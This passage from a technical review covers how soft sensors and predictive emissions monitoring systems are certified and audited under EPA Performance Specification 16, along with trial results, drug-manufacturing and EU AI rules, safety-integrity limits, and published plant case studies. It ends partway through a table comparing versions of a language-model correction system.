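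But an envelope made of minimums and maximums can allow combinations of readings that the plant almost never produces. Suppose it allows each of the two neighbouring tray thermometers from the earlier example, which have a correlation of 0.9, to read between −2.5 and 2.5 standard deviations. Readings of 2 and −2 are then inside the envelope, although their Q is 8, against a limit of 0.66. EPA's rules leave this kind of fault to a separate sensor check. The rules also normally require at least three inputs, so a one-input model like the refinery's on the Slovnaft gasoil unit would need special permission.

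### Comparison with a reference method

After the company trains the model, testers measure the stack gas with one of EPA's reference methods and compare the results with the model's estimates for the same minutes. They test at a low load (between the minimum safe load and 50 per cent of the maximum), a high load (between 80 per cent and the maximum), and one in between. An excess-emission PEMS needs three runs at each load, or nine in all, while a compliance PEMS needs nine at each, or 27 in all. In a typical run, the testers sample for at least 21 minutes, seven at each of three points across the stack.

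The main result is the relative accuracy, which is really a measure of error, so lower is better:

cc = t × S / √n

RA = 100 × (|d| + |cc|) / R

Here d is the mean difference between the reference method and the PEMS, S is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of runs, and R is the mean of the reference measurements. The confidence coefficient, cc, allows for the chance that a few runs have made the average error look too small. The factor t comes from a statistical table and is 2.306 for nine runs.

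Suppose nine runs give a reference mean of 120 ppm, a mean difference of 6 ppm and a standard deviation of 5 ppm. The confidence coefficient is then 2.306 × 5 / 3, or 3.84 ppm, and the relative accuracy is (6 + 3.84) / 120, or 8.2 per cent. The limit at this concentration is 10 per cent, so the model passes. If the standard deviation doubles, the confidence coefficient doubles too and the model fails.

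| Case | Standard deviation | cc | Relative accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine runs | 5 ppm | 3.84 ppm | 8.2% | Pass |
| Nine runs, twice the scatter | 10 ppm | 7.69 ppm | 11.4% | Fail |
| Fifteen runs, twice the scatter | 10 ppm | 5.54 ppm | 9.6% | Pass |
| Nine runs, twice the scatter, emission limit of 300 ppm | 10 ppm | 7.69 ppm | 4.6% | Pass |

Fifteen runs help because cc measures uncertainty about the average error, and that uncertainty shrinks with more runs. The scatter between runs stays the same. With a mean difference of 6 ppm and a standard deviation of 10 ppm, the true figure would still be more than 16 ppm above the estimate in about one run in six. The last row gives a more lenient calculation for stacks that emit less than half of what their permits allow. The company divides by the permit limit instead of the measured mean, since a moderate error at that level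 is unlikely to hide a violation.

Companies may also do extra runs and drop up to three (three per load for a compliance PEMS), as long as they report every run. Dropping the three worst of twelve makes the scatter look smaller than it is.

The 10 per cent limit applies above 100 ppm. Between 10 and 100 ppm the limit is 20 per cent, and below 10 ppm the mean difference may be up to 2 ppm. EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for PS 16* (2023) confirms that quarterly audits use the same sliding scale. The allowed error therefore drops abruptly at 100 ppm, from nearly 20 ppm for a stack at 99 ppm to about 10 ppm for one at 101 ppm.

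### Bias, variance and correlation

A compliance PEMS also has to go through three statistical tests on the same runs.

The bias test uses the mid-load runs. If the mean difference (reference minus estimate) is greater than cc, the company must multiply all later estimates by a correction factor. In the first case above, the mean difference of 6 is greater than the cc of 3.84, so the model passes on accuracy but needs a factor of about 1.05, which raises its average from 114 to 120 ppm. A model that reads too high has a negative mean difference and needs no correction, so the test protects the public only from understatement.

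Noise can keep this test from detecting a bias. A model that reads 4 ppm low on average, with a standard deviation of 8 ppm, has a cc of 6.15 ppm and a relative accuracy of 8.5 per cent. It passes the accuracy requirement, and the company leaves the bias in place because 4 is less than 6.15. The company would correct the same bias in a model whose errors varied less.

The F-test compares the variance of the estimates with the variance of the reference measurements at each load. With nine runs, the estimates fail if their variance is more than 3.44 times as large, which corresponds to a standard deviation 1.85 times as large. This catches a model whose estimates fluctuate while the stack's emissions are steady. A model whose estimates never change easily passes the F-test. The correlation test is meant to catch that model, and it requires a correlation of at least 0.8 between estimates and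 reference measurements across all the runs together.

Several waivers weaken these tests. EPA drops all three tests at any load where the reference method measures less than 10 ppm or less than 5 per cent of the emission standard. It waives the correlation test if the process cannot vary enough to produce a meaningful result, or if the initial data are autocorrelated or have a signal-to-noise ratio below 4.

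### What a pass shows

A pass shows that the model's average error was small at three loads, on the fuel and in the weather of the test, with working instruments. It is weaker evidence of how well the model follows changes at any one load. Suppose a stack emits 80, 120 and 160 ppm on average at low, middle and high load, and varies around each average with a standard deviation of 10 ppm for reasons unrelated to load. A table of just those three averages would typically meet every requirement except the rule about three inputs. Its relative accuracy would be 9.6, 6.4 and 4.8 per cent, its F ratio would be zero, and its correlation with the reference method would be about 0.96, because almost all the variation in the pooled data comes from the changes of load.

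Sampling at three loads is still much better than the random split of old records that made the Slovnaft models look more accurate than they were, because the test data are new and the company has to change the plant's load deliberately. But all the runs may come from the same few days. If a catalyst ages or a burner fouls afterwards, p(y | x) changes, and the certification runs can't measure that change.

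### Checks after certification

EPA requires repeated checks to deal with later changes. Every day, a sensor evaluation system must look for faulty inputs by cross-checking them with a model, comparing duplicate instruments, or checking readings at a known operating point. Replacing a failed reading with a calculated one, as some systems do, requires EPA's approval in advance.

In each quarter without a yearly test, the company audits the PEMS by comparing its estimates with at least three half-hour measurements from a portable analyser or a reference method. The yearly test takes at least nine runs at the normal load. Neither the audit nor the yearly test includes the statistical tests or has to cover several loads. If a PEMS passes every quarterly audit for a year and then the next yearly test, the company can do a single audit halfway through the following year instead. Quarterly audits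 resume if the PEMS fails.

These audits usually catch large errors but miss small ones. If the differences have a standard deviation of 5 ppm at 120 ppm, the average of three runs has a standard deviation of 2.9 ppm. A model with a new bias of 15 ppm then fails the audit about 85 per cent of the time, but one with a bias of 6 ppm passes about 98 per cent of the time and, as the first worked example shows, can also pass the yearly test. A normal year of audits yields 18 reference runs, as many as a refinery laboratory taking one sample a day produces in 18 days. A CUSUM on those runs would often find the 6 ppm bias within the year, at no extra cost, but EPA does not require one.

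If a PEMS fails an audit, the company has to certify it again from the start. The same applies after any change that could significantly alter emissions, such as turbine ageing, a modified process or new emission controls. EPA gives the example of a company that certified its PEMS with the unit running at 80 to 100 per cent of its range and later wants to run it at 50 to 100 per cent. The company has 60 operating days or 180 calendar days to recertify, whichever ends first. It also needs a new accuracy test if it replaces an important sensor with one that has a different output or scaling.

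The scheme works for a model that stays the same between tests. A recursive model's coefficients would have drifted by the next audit, and EPA's list of triggers does not specify how much drift counts as a change to the model.

### Tests with failed sensors

Before the specification existed, EPA paid for a trial that went further than certification does now. Southern Research Institute's *ANR Pipeline Company Parametric Emissions Monitoring System (PEMS)* (2000) describes the trial, which used a 6,000-horsepower, 16-cylinder gas engine that drove compressors at a pipeline station in the American Midwest. The pipeline company, ANR, had built a PEMS that estimated a baseline from engine speed and torque, then adjusted it for ignition timing, fuel efficiency, and the temperature and pressure of the combustion air. In July 1999 a contractor measured the exhaust while ANR ran the engine through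 normal and abnormal conditions, and ANR fitted the model to these measurements. The institute returned in August with a different contractor.

In 12 runs of 21 minutes at four combinations of speed and torque, the results in grams per horsepower-hour were:

| Pollutant | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.60 | 0.14 | 11.1% |
| Carbon dioxide | 10.9 | 7.41 | 3.9% |
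| Carbon monoxide | −0.07 | 0.05 | 6.8% |
| Hydrocarbons | −0.63 | 0.12 | 34.2% |

The institute judged the first three against the 20 per cent limit for analysers and called them excellent. The nitrogen oxides result would have failed the 10 per cent limit that EPA adopted nine years later, but nearly all of that error was a steady bias, so a correction factor would have brought it well within the limit.

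Much of the bias probably came from the measurements that ANR had used to fit the model. When the two contractors measured the same exhaust side by side, they differed by 11 per cent on nitrogen oxides and 79 per cent on hydrocarbons. ANR's contractor had cooled the hydrocarbon sample, which the reference method forbids because condensation can remove part of it. The contractor had also set the analyser to a range of 10,000 ppm for a gas with about 1,000 ppm. Nobody established the exact cause. The model fitted its data well enough, and its hydrocarbon estimates rose and fell with engine speed, so only a second, independent measurement could show that their overall level was wrong.

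In another 24 runs, ANR upset the engine itself, pushing each of the four adjusting variables too high and too low at three combinations of speed and torque until the PEMS raised an alert or an alarm. The estimates for nitrogen oxides stayed within 20 per cent of the reference method in 18 of the runs, according to EPA's *ETV Joint Verification Statement* (2000). With the ignition timing set high, however, measured emissions rose by about 1 gram per horsepower-hour, while the estimate rose by 0.14 at most and ended up 14 to 24 per cent too low. The estimate was also 8 to 23 per cent too low when efficiency fell and emissions rose. The report accepts ANR's claim that the PEMS overestimates emissions when it becomes inaccurate, but these runs contradict it.

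A test of an estimate does not certify a controller that acts on it. For example, an optimiser seeking better fuel economy under a limit on nitrogen oxides might advance the ignition timing, because the estimate would register almost none of the extra nitrogen oxides.

A separate set of 20 runs simulated failed sensors. After ten minutes of normal running, the testers altered a sensor's signal inside the control software, in up to three steps of ten minutes each, until it passed its alarm level. In eight runs they altered each of the four sensors alone, once upward and once downward, and in the other twelve they altered pairs. False readings of ignition timing and fuel flow did little harm to the nitrogen oxide estimates, which stayed within about 25 per cent.

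Air temperature and pressure had duplicate sensors, and ANR had designed the PEMS to use whichever reading gave the higher estimate of nitrogen oxides. It did so, but the same signals also controlled the engine. When the testers made one temperature sensor read too high, the controller cooled the air, so real emissions fell while the estimate stayed high. When they made a pressure sensor read too low, the controller raised the pressure until the engine nearly shut down. When they made a temperature sensor and a pressure sensor both read too low, the estimate was more than three times the measured value, and the testers had to stop. They cut six of the 20 runs short, several because the engine was misfiring or overheating.

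The duplicate sensors also helped operators interpret alarms. If only one of a pair raised an alarm, that sensor had probably failed, and if both did, the engine had a problem. When a variable had only one sensor, the operator could not tell from the PEMS whether the sensor or the engine was at fault.

A year later, Southern Research Institute's *Parametric Emissions Monitoring System (PEMS)* (2001) set out a guideline based on the trial. It tells testers to first review the vendor's planned response to each failure, then inject false signals and compare the estimates with a reference method. It also warns them not to push an engine over its legal emission limit, which rules out testing some of the conditions where an accurate estimate matters most. EPA's specification makes testing the sensor alerts optional, so a company can certify a PEMS without showing how it behaves when an instrument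 fails.

### Objections from the companies

The proposed specification and some smaller rule changes drew 42 comment letters, most of them about PEMS. EPA's *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009) summarises them with the agency's replies. The most common themes were cost and unequal treatment. EPA had earlier published draft guidance with a 20 per cent accuracy limit, the same as for analysers, and approved several systems under it. Commenters objected that a PEMS would now have to be twice as accurate as an analyser used for the same purpose, and one predicted that the added cost would end the use of PEMS.

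EPA answered that the analyser limit dated from the 1970s and that modern analysers do much better. Its data from installed PEMS showed that the great majority could meet 10 per cent repeatedly. This is decent evidence that the limit is achievable, although the data would not include systems that had failed and gone out of use. EPA's answer does not explain why the old 20 per cent limit should remain for plants that choose an analyser, so the companies' complaint on that point was fair.

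They also objected to the quarterly audits. Some thought PEMS were inherently reliable, but EPA replied that nobody had sent data to support this. Others pointed out that a portable analyser accurate to 20 per cent cannot confirm that a PEMS is accurate to 10 per cent. EPA cited a study in which portable analysers gave results comparable to the reference method, but the study covered only two gas-fired sources at low concentrations. Companies that distrust portable analysers can use the reference method, which costs more.

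EPA conceded several points, adopting the looser limits for low concentrations, the waivers of the correlation test, and the reduced audits for good performers, which one commenter had called important for remote sites. It refused to drop the mid-year audit because a fault could otherwise last too long. It also declined to lengthen the certification test to match the one for emissions trading, because that would make PEMS "economically impractical". A longer test would reveal more about drift and seasonal effects, but fewer companies would use PEMS.

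After its trial, ANR raised a different objection, that test vans routinely give different results and the protocols are too rigid to allow for this. It asked regulators to accept such variation and, where possible, to use the same equipment, operator and method each time. Using one van would make repeated tests easier to compare and drift easier to see. But it would also have hidden the hydrocarbon error, which was found only because a second contractor brought its own instruments.

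### Drug manufacturing and models that keep learning

Drug makers use soft sensors to estimate properties such as the moisture of a powder or the drug content of a tablet. The more a decision about the product depends on a model, the more evidence regulators expect for it. Guidance from the International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and industry, treats a model as high-impact if its prediction is a significant indicator of product quality, for instance when it replaces a laboratory assay. Such a model needs validation on independent data and then regular comparison with the reference method. EPA follows the same reasoning in requiring 9 test runs for some models and 27 for others.

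The European Union has proposed rules specifically for AI in drug manufacturing. The draft rules, Annex 22, would be added to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, the standard inspectors apply to drug factories. RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI* reported that the Commission opened a consultation on the draft on 7 July 2025. Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with an international association of inspectorates.

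For a model with fixed parameters that gives the same output for the same input, the draft's requirements are similar to EPA's. The company must describe the intended use and the range of inputs, set acceptance criteria in advance, and test the model on data not used in training. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Once the model is in use, the company must monitor its performance and check whether new inputs still resemble those tested. Where appropriate, the model should also report its confidence and return "undecided" when this is too low, a provision that EPA's specification lacks.

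According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the draft said that dynamic, adaptive and probabilistic models, including generative AI and large language models, should not be used in critical applications, meaning those that affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Language models could be used in non-critical work, where a qualified person has to check their output.

The argument against models that keep learning is that they can change after a test, so the result may no longer apply. The coefficients of the recursive model in the Dow study changed sign, which shows how large the change can be. A strict reading of the draft would also seem to exclude recursive and just-in-time soft sensors, and perhaps even automatic bias updates. Excluding them would be a real loss, because a frozen model's predictions also drift. Triggered retraining fits the draft better, since engineers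 can approve each new version before it goes into service.

A test can measure how often a model's varying outputs are wrong. If a model gives a wrong answer on one per cent of attempts, a single attempt at each test case will usually miss the error, but over 100 uses the chance of at least one wrong answer is 63 per cent. Testers can measure the error rate by repeating each case many times. Forcing a language model to pick its most probable output every time would make it nearly repeatable, but no more correct. Inspectors have good reason to want repeatability, since it makes a test easier to interpret, but it is a poor substitute for a measured error rate.

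GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many companies made a related argument in the consultation. They opposed a categorical ban on particular technologies and asked for rules based on risk and intended use. EMA has been reconsidering the exclusion and scheduled a workshop on it for 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to Scilife, a software vendor, the inspectors aim to send a final text to the Commission in the fourth quarter of 2026. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still described the annex as a draft in its October 2026 update, so drug makers do not yet have to follow it.

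### Safety functions

The ANR engine nearly shut down because one signal fed both the estimate and the controls. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, guards against this by requiring those systems to be independent of the ordinary controls, which HSE also asks for. The standard also allows a company to claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from the ordinary controls. A soft sensor, an MPC or a learned controller in that layer falls under this limit, however well it has performed.

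Reducing risk by more than a factor of ten requires a function built to a safety integrity level (SIL). A function that acts only on demand may fail between one time in ten and one time in a hundred at SIL 1, and between one time in a hundred and one time in a thousand at SIL 2.

Acceptance tests like EPA's cannot support such figures. If a model gets through 27 independent trials without a dangerous failure, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails less than 10.5 per cent of the time, just short of SIL 1. Showing a rate below one in a hundred takes about 300 trials without a failure, and below one in a thousand about 3,000, all under conditions that represent real emergencies. Engineers instead reach these levels by using simple devices with known failure rates, duplicating them, testing them regularly and controlling every step of the design. A trained model can give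 a wrong answer for an unfamiliar input even when its hardware is flawless, and no table gives failure rates for such errors. IEC 61508, the parent standard, recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

*ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a 2024 technical report, considers how AI could be used in or near safety functions. It ranks uses by how closely the AI is involved with the safety function, from making decisions within it, to helping engineers develop it, to having no influence on it. It also sorts the technology into three classes. In Class I, existing safety standards are enough to develop and review the AI. In Class II, they are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods to make up for the shortfall. In Class III, no known methods are enough. A linear soft sensor with three coefficients would probably fit Class I, because an engineer can work out its response to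 every possible input. A language-model agent that composes its own plans very likely belongs in Class III.

The report gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC set out to follow it with a technical specification, *ISO/IEC TS 22440*, which covers requirements, guidance and examples. Until such requirements have a record of use, the practical choice is to keep the AI out of the automatic shutdown systems (trips), as in the *OperAItor* simulation.

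### Official guidance and law on AI in plant control

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand the particular risks of AI, use it only where it has a clear advantage over simpler tools, set up governance and testing, and keep people in charge with a safe fallback if the AI fails. They advise against letting language models make safety decisions in plants. They also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI access to that network. This arrangement suits an advisory soft sensor but rules out closed-loop control from outside.

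The guidance is voluntary and contains no pass mark comparable to EPA's 10 per cent. An operator could follow all of it and still not know how often a given model is wrong. The guidance does cover attackers who feed the model false data, which EPA's tests leave out. The ANR trial changed one or two signals at a time, but an attacker could change all of them together and keep Q low.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it covers fewer plants than its wording about critical infrastructure might suggest. It classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This would include an AI component that protects a gas network from overpressure, but not a soft sensor that tracks product quality in a refinery. AI can also be high-risk when it is a safety component of a product such as pressure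 equipment, if EU law already requires an outside body to assess that product.

The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, make it keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it and it is suitably accurate. The act leaves the accuracy figure to the supplier and to technical standards. The company using the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, ensure that the input data the company controls are relevant, and keep the logs for at least six months. If the system presents a risk, the company must stop using it and inform the supplier and the authorities. The company must also report serious incidents.

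The act allows models to keep learning within limits, whereas EPA does not address them and the draft of Annex 22 bans them. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the supplier planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. A supplier could therefore set limits in advance on bias updates or coefficient changes and have the assessment cover the whole range. The supplier would then have to test the extremes of that range as well as the starting model.

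The EU AI Act's duties on critical infrastructure were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026, and those on safety components of regulated products in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, because the technical standards that suppliers need were not ready.

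## Performance records of soft sensors in working plants

An acceptance test usually lasts a few days, so only records kept in service can show how a soft sensor performs through months of changing feeds, failing instruments and new controllers. Most public records come from the engineers who built the sensor, and companies have little reason to report on sensors they switched off. The published cases are therefore good evidence of what a soft sensor can do, but weak evidence of how a typical one performs.

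### Showa Denko's ethylene columns

At Showa Denko's plant in Oita, Japan, two connected columns remove ethane from ethylene. The ethane left in the product must not exceed a limit, but removing more than necessary costs money, so the goal is to run just below the limit. A gas chromatograph measures the ethane, but its results come late and are sometimes wrong.

Kamohara and colleagues built a soft sensor to estimate the ethane from 17 process variables, mostly temperatures, pressures and flows. Because a column responds slowly, they gave the model each variable's value at 20 moments, from the present to 275 minutes earlier. PLS condensed the resulting 340 inputs into 20 combinations (latent variables). The training data ran from December 2001 to February 2002 and left out periods of abnormal operation or instrument failure.

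They set the limits at 200 for T² and 100 for Q, so that 99 per cent of normal readings would fall below each. If the 20 combinations were normally distributed, the 99 per cent limit for T² would be only about 38. The much higher limit suggests that the plant's ordinary data contained many extreme values and a limit taken from a statistics table would have caused constant false alarms.

The published results cover 96 days in November 2001, May to mid-June 2002, and August 2002. The estimate was almost always within 10 per cent of the chromatograph's reading. The exception lasted about 100 hours in late May, when something went wrong in the plant and the operators changed the operating conditions considerably. The estimate became badly wrong, and both T² and Q rose far above their limits. The monitor could therefore warn operators to ignore the estimate before the chromatograph's reading arrived.

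By August, six months after the training data ended, the plant had installed a new controller. This raised T², but the estimates stayed accurate. A system that withdrew estimates whenever T² was high could have discarded good ones just as the new controller was making the plant more profitable.

Kamohara and colleagues also used the soft sensor to check the chromatograph. Plants usually blame the soft sensor when the two disagree, according to Kano and Ogawa, but a blocked sampling line can make the analyser wrong instead. The Showa Denko engineers settled on four rules:

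| Gap between analyser and estimate | T² and Q | Verdict on the analyser |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Normal | Working |
| Small | High | Working, but unclear |
| Large | Normal | Faulty |
| Large | High | Working |

The last rule treats the estimate as wrong because the plant has left the conditions in the model's training data. But an analyser can also fail during an upset, and the rule then misses the fault. The rule is riskier after a lasting change such as the new controller. If T² stays above its limit for months, the rules cannot identify a faulty analyser during that time, so engineers have to reset the limits once they are satisfied that the new conditions are normal.

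This is one of the best-documented cases, but it includes only one upset. Not counting the training months, the plots leave out about 109 days between the first period and the last. The November results predate the training data, so the engineers must have calculated them afterwards from stored records. They built sensors for two ethylene fractionators and published results for one.

### A pressure change in a gasoline column

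Showa Denko's cracked-gasoline column, also at Oita, was a harder case because the laboratory measured its aromatic content (benzene, toluene and similar compounds) only once a day. Kano and Ogawa describe a comparison of two adaptive models over about 300 days, from February to December 2007. The first, a recursive PLS model, gave biased estimates from around day 100, when the plant changed the pressure of a compressor.

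The second was a just-in-time model that chose past samples by their distance from the current inputs and used Q to check whether the inputs in those samples moved together as the current ones did. It started with 300 days of earlier records and added new results as they came in. Its root mean squared error was 0.90, against 1.33 for the recursive model, and its correlation with the laboratory results was 0.83, against 0.67. These figures give a 32 per cent reduction in error, although the paper's text gives about 28 per cent.

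The comparison leaves out the simplest remedy, a bias update. If the two models had the same scatter, a constant bias of about 1.2 percentage points over the last 200 days would explain the whole difference between them. A bias update with λ = 0.3 would remove 97 per cent of that bias after ten laboratory results. The just-in-time model may still be better, but the test doesn't show that a plant needs one to recover from a pressure change.

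The comparison also appears to have been run on stored data. Kano and Ogawa do not report that the just-in-time model ran in the control room, and they conclude only that it "would have a potential" for maintaining soft sensors in the real world.

### Emission models at Dow and a crude unit in Singapore

Dow Chemical has a longer record of live service, with models that estimate stack emissions. In 2004 Dow was due to replace a vendor-installed system and found that building its own would cost much less. Its engineers tried PLS and genetic programming, which evolves formulas by repeatedly combining and altering the ones that fit best. The evolved formulas did better, so Dow put them into service. When an input instrument fails, the system substitutes a backup value and continues estimating. By 2008 Dow had recorded four years of compliance with the EPA's requirements.

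The record covers four years, which is long for a soft sensor with legal consequences. But compliance is pass or fail, so the record doesn't show how large the errors were between tests. It also ends before EPA adopted its 10 per cent accuracy limit in 2009. The backup values prevent gaps in the record but can also let a broken instrument go unrepaired, so it would help to know how many hours the models ran on those values.

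Liu, Srinivasan and SelvaGuru (2008), in *Practical Challenges In Developing Data-Driven Soft Sensors For Quality Prediction*, give more detail about a neural network that ran live at a Singapore refinery. It estimated a product's D90, the temperature by which 90 per cent of a sample has boiled off in a standard test. The crude distillation unit already had an analyser, but its results came about an hour late. The refinery also ran a more accurate laboratory test once or twice a day. The analyser and laboratory results sometimes differed by as much as 10 °C, although the refinery needed accuracy to within 3 °C. The feed also kept changing, with seven significantly different types of crude in one month.

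The engineers started with two years of records at ten-minute intervals. They removed outliers and kept only the records where the analyser and laboratory measurements agreed well, which left about 10 per cent. This gave the network clean examples, but probably fewer from periods when the crude was changing and the two measurements were hardest to match.

For two weeks in August 2007, the results against the laboratory were:

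| | Soft sensor | Analyser |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 2.7 °C | 3.3 °C |
| Standard deviation of error | 3.5 °C | 4.1 °C |
| Mean absolute error, without laboratory outliers | 2.4 °C | 3.0 °C |

Two weeks would yield at most about 40 laboratory results, so an advantage of 0.6 °C could be chance. An estimate that roughly matches the analyser and arrives an hour sooner is still useful. But if the errors are normally distributed around zero, about four in ten are larger than 3 °C, though some of that is the laboratory's own error. The builders were also still working on how the model should update itself for a new crude, when a refinery with a changing feed would most need the model.

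A plant deciding whether to rely on a soft sensor would want to know how often its estimate is unavailable. Neither Kamohara and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report how often operators or a monitor withdrew the estimate. The May upset at Showa Denko took up about 4 per cent of the hours plotted. Even if a sensor is unavailable for only 4 per cent of the time, those hours are likely to be when the product is most at risk.

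### A reliance index for chip factories

Semiconductor factories call soft sensing "virtual metrology". They estimate properties such as film thickness from the signals of the equipment that processes each silicon wafer. A factory may measure only one wafer in a cassette of 25, so it has no reference measurement for the other 24. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2007) proposed a reliance index to judge each estimate.

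The method trains two different models on the same data, typically a neural network that supplies the estimate and a linear regression that checks it. It then draws a normal curve around each model's result and measures how much the two curves overlap. A patent for the method, *Method for evaluating reliance level of a virtual metrology system*, writes the overlap as an integral, which simplifies to

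RI = 2 [1 − Φ(|z_N − z_R| / 2)]

where z_N and z_R are the two results in standard deviations of past measurements, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The index is 1 when the models agree exactly, 0.62 when they differ by one standard deviation, and 0.32 when they differ by two.

The factory derives the threshold from the largest error it can accept. If E is that error as a fraction of the average measurement ȳ, and s is the standard deviation of the measurements, then

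RI_T = 2 [1 − Φ(ȳE / 2s)]

In the patent's example, a 3 per cent limit gives a threshold of 0.567, which the index reaches when the two models differ by about 1.15 standard deviations.

A second index measures how far the wafer's process data lie from the training data, much as T² does. Its threshold is two to three times the highest value in training, which is far more lenient than a 99 per cent limit. The operator sees a green light if both indexes are good and a red one if both are bad. Blue means the models' predictions agree but the wafer's data are unusual. Yellow means the predictions differ even though the data are ordinary, so the regression may be at fault.

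The example has 125 wafers. The first 100 were used to train the models, the 101st was measured and used to adjust them, and the last 24 had only estimates. Of those 24, two got a red light, one got a blue light and 21 got green. For one of the red wafers, the method traced the largest deviation to the 13th of 24 process parameters, so an engineer could check that parameter first. Because nobody had measured the last 24 wafers, the example can't show whether the red estimates were wrong or the green ones right.

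The index also measures how closely two models agree, not how closely either matches the wafer. If ageing equipment changes p(y | x) but not the signals, both models can be wrong by the same amount, and the index will stay near 1. According to the patent, using a second model in place of a real measurement causes errors, and the second index is meant to compensate for them. But that index uses only the process data, so it can't detect this kind of ageing either.

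Factories also want to use virtual metrology for run-to-run control, which adjusts the settings for the next wafers based on the results of earlier ones. In *Run-to-run control utilizing virtual metrology with reliance index*, Kao, Cheng and colleagues (2013) warn that acting on an unreliable estimate may be worse than having no estimate. Their controller takes both indexes into account. They tested it in five simulated rounds, each representing a change to the process or equipment after maintenance, and reported no factory trial.

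### Recent studies and stored data

Researchers now often have years of plant data, but not from years of having a soft sensor in service. *Predictive Analytics in the Petrochemical Industry* (Dias, Oliveira and colleagues, 2020) used 21 months of records from a Portuguese refinery to estimate the octane number of gasoline from 41 process variables. It compared methods on the stored data and described industrial use as a prospect. *Soft Sensing of LPG Processes Using Deep Learning* (Sifakis, Sarantinoudis and colleagues, 2023) used two years of minute-by-minute refinery data on liquefied petroleum gas. The refinery typically tested the gas in its tank once a day, so a day could pass before anyone noticed a bad batch. The researchers also tested on stored data, and they intended the sensor to complement the laboratory rather than replace it.

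Papers from 2025 and 2026 discuss updating models more, but still report few long records of live service. Sun, Brigman and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Soft Sensors for Process Industries*, propose updating a model as equipment and materials gradually change. They tried the approach on a delayed coker, a unit that heats heavy oil until it cracks, and called its long-term predictions of tube metal temperature "promising". They present this as a case study to validate the method, which is weaker evidence than a service record that includes failures.

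*Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) tests a new soft-sensor method offline and discusses both scheduled and triggered retraining. It leaves the plant to choose the trigger's settings, which are the hardest part of the retraining policy.

The most realistic of the recent tests replays two real chip-factory datasets in time order. It appears in *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026), by Choi, Lee and colleagues, a team that includes several Samsung engineers. Their method keeps a main model fixed and adds two small corrections that update after each wafer. One adjusts for signals whose effect has changed, and the other removes recent offsets for a particular processing environment, such as one chamber. On data held back until the end, the method beat the strongest existing methods by 6.1 per cent on one dataset and 10.1 per cent on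 the other, averaged over three error measures.

Replaying the data in order avoids the random split that made the Slovnaft models look better than they were. But in this test, the model receives each wafer's true measurement right after estimating it. In a factory, measurements often come late and cover only a sample of the wafers, so there would be less data for correcting the model. Stored data also can't show how engineers would have reacted to a wrong estimate, or what a controller would have done with it.

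### Sorting faults before retraining

*An embedded KPI-based advisory framework for monitoring and diagnosis of soft sensor* (Shahid, Zabiri and Taqvi, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether a soft sensor that has become less accurate needs retraining. The framework divides the record into windows and tracks T² and Q, how often they exceed their limits, and whether R² (the share of the product's variation that the model explains) recovers. It uses these measures to separate short process faults from long ones. The consistency of T² or Q from window to window then indicates whether the process or the model is at fault.

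They tested three faults:

| Fault | What the framework found | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Short process fault | T² alarms 7%, Q alarms 8%, R² recovers quickly | Leave the model alone |
| Long process fault | T² and Q alarms both about 19%, R² does not recover | Investigate the process |
| Model fault | Inconsistent behaviour, with a persistent bias in Q | Retrain or choose new inputs |

The framework would stop a plant from refitting a sound model to data from an upset. But the test used a simulation of a pilot-scale distillation column, where the researchers knew which fault they had introduced. A slow process fault and an outdated model can look very similar in a live plant, and one example of each is too few to show how often the framework would confuse them.

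R² can also fall when a plant is better controlled. Suppose the estimate's errors always have a standard deviation of 0.5. When the product varies with a standard deviation of 1, R² is 0.75. If better control cuts that variation to 0.6, R² falls to 0.31, and the framework could report a fault even though the estimate is as accurate as before. R² also depends on reference measurements, so with one laboratory result a day, it would take weeks to see whether R² had recovered.

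### Language models that adapt or correct a soft sensor

Operators often know about a change before it appears in the statistics. They may note a new ore or a repaired pump in the shift log, but an ordinary soft sensor cannot use such notes. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes ROAM, a system that uses a language model to read them. ROAM leaves the soft sensor unchanged and adds a correction to its output.

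At the start of each operating period, the language model reads the logs, maintenance records and some early statistics, and estimates which of five problems is likely: a constant measurement error, a scaling error, a hidden change in load, a change in how fast the process responds, or a change in the relation between the inputs and the product. For each, it gives a direction, a strength and a confidence. ROAM converts these into an initial estimate with an uncertainty, then revises it as delayed reference measurements and other evidence arrive. Safety limits shrink the correction when the uncertainty is high or conditions are unlike those in training.

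The researchers tested ROAM on simulated penicillin production and on stored scenarios from a thickener in Nanjing, China, a 50-metre tank in which solids settle out of mining waste. They did not test it in live control, and they name longer closed-loop tests as future work. In the thickener, some changes showed clearly in the instruments, and others, such as a failure in chemical dosing, were nearly hidden. For one neural network, the mean absolute errors, in thousandths, were:

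| Version | Hidden changes | Visible changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original soft sensor | 23.0 | 0.67 |
| Corrected from reference measurements only | 20.5 | 0.66 |
| All numerical evidence, no language model | 18.5 | 0.56 |
| Full ROAM with language model | 18.3 | 0.55 |
| Language model, safety limits removed | 5.3 | 0.73 |

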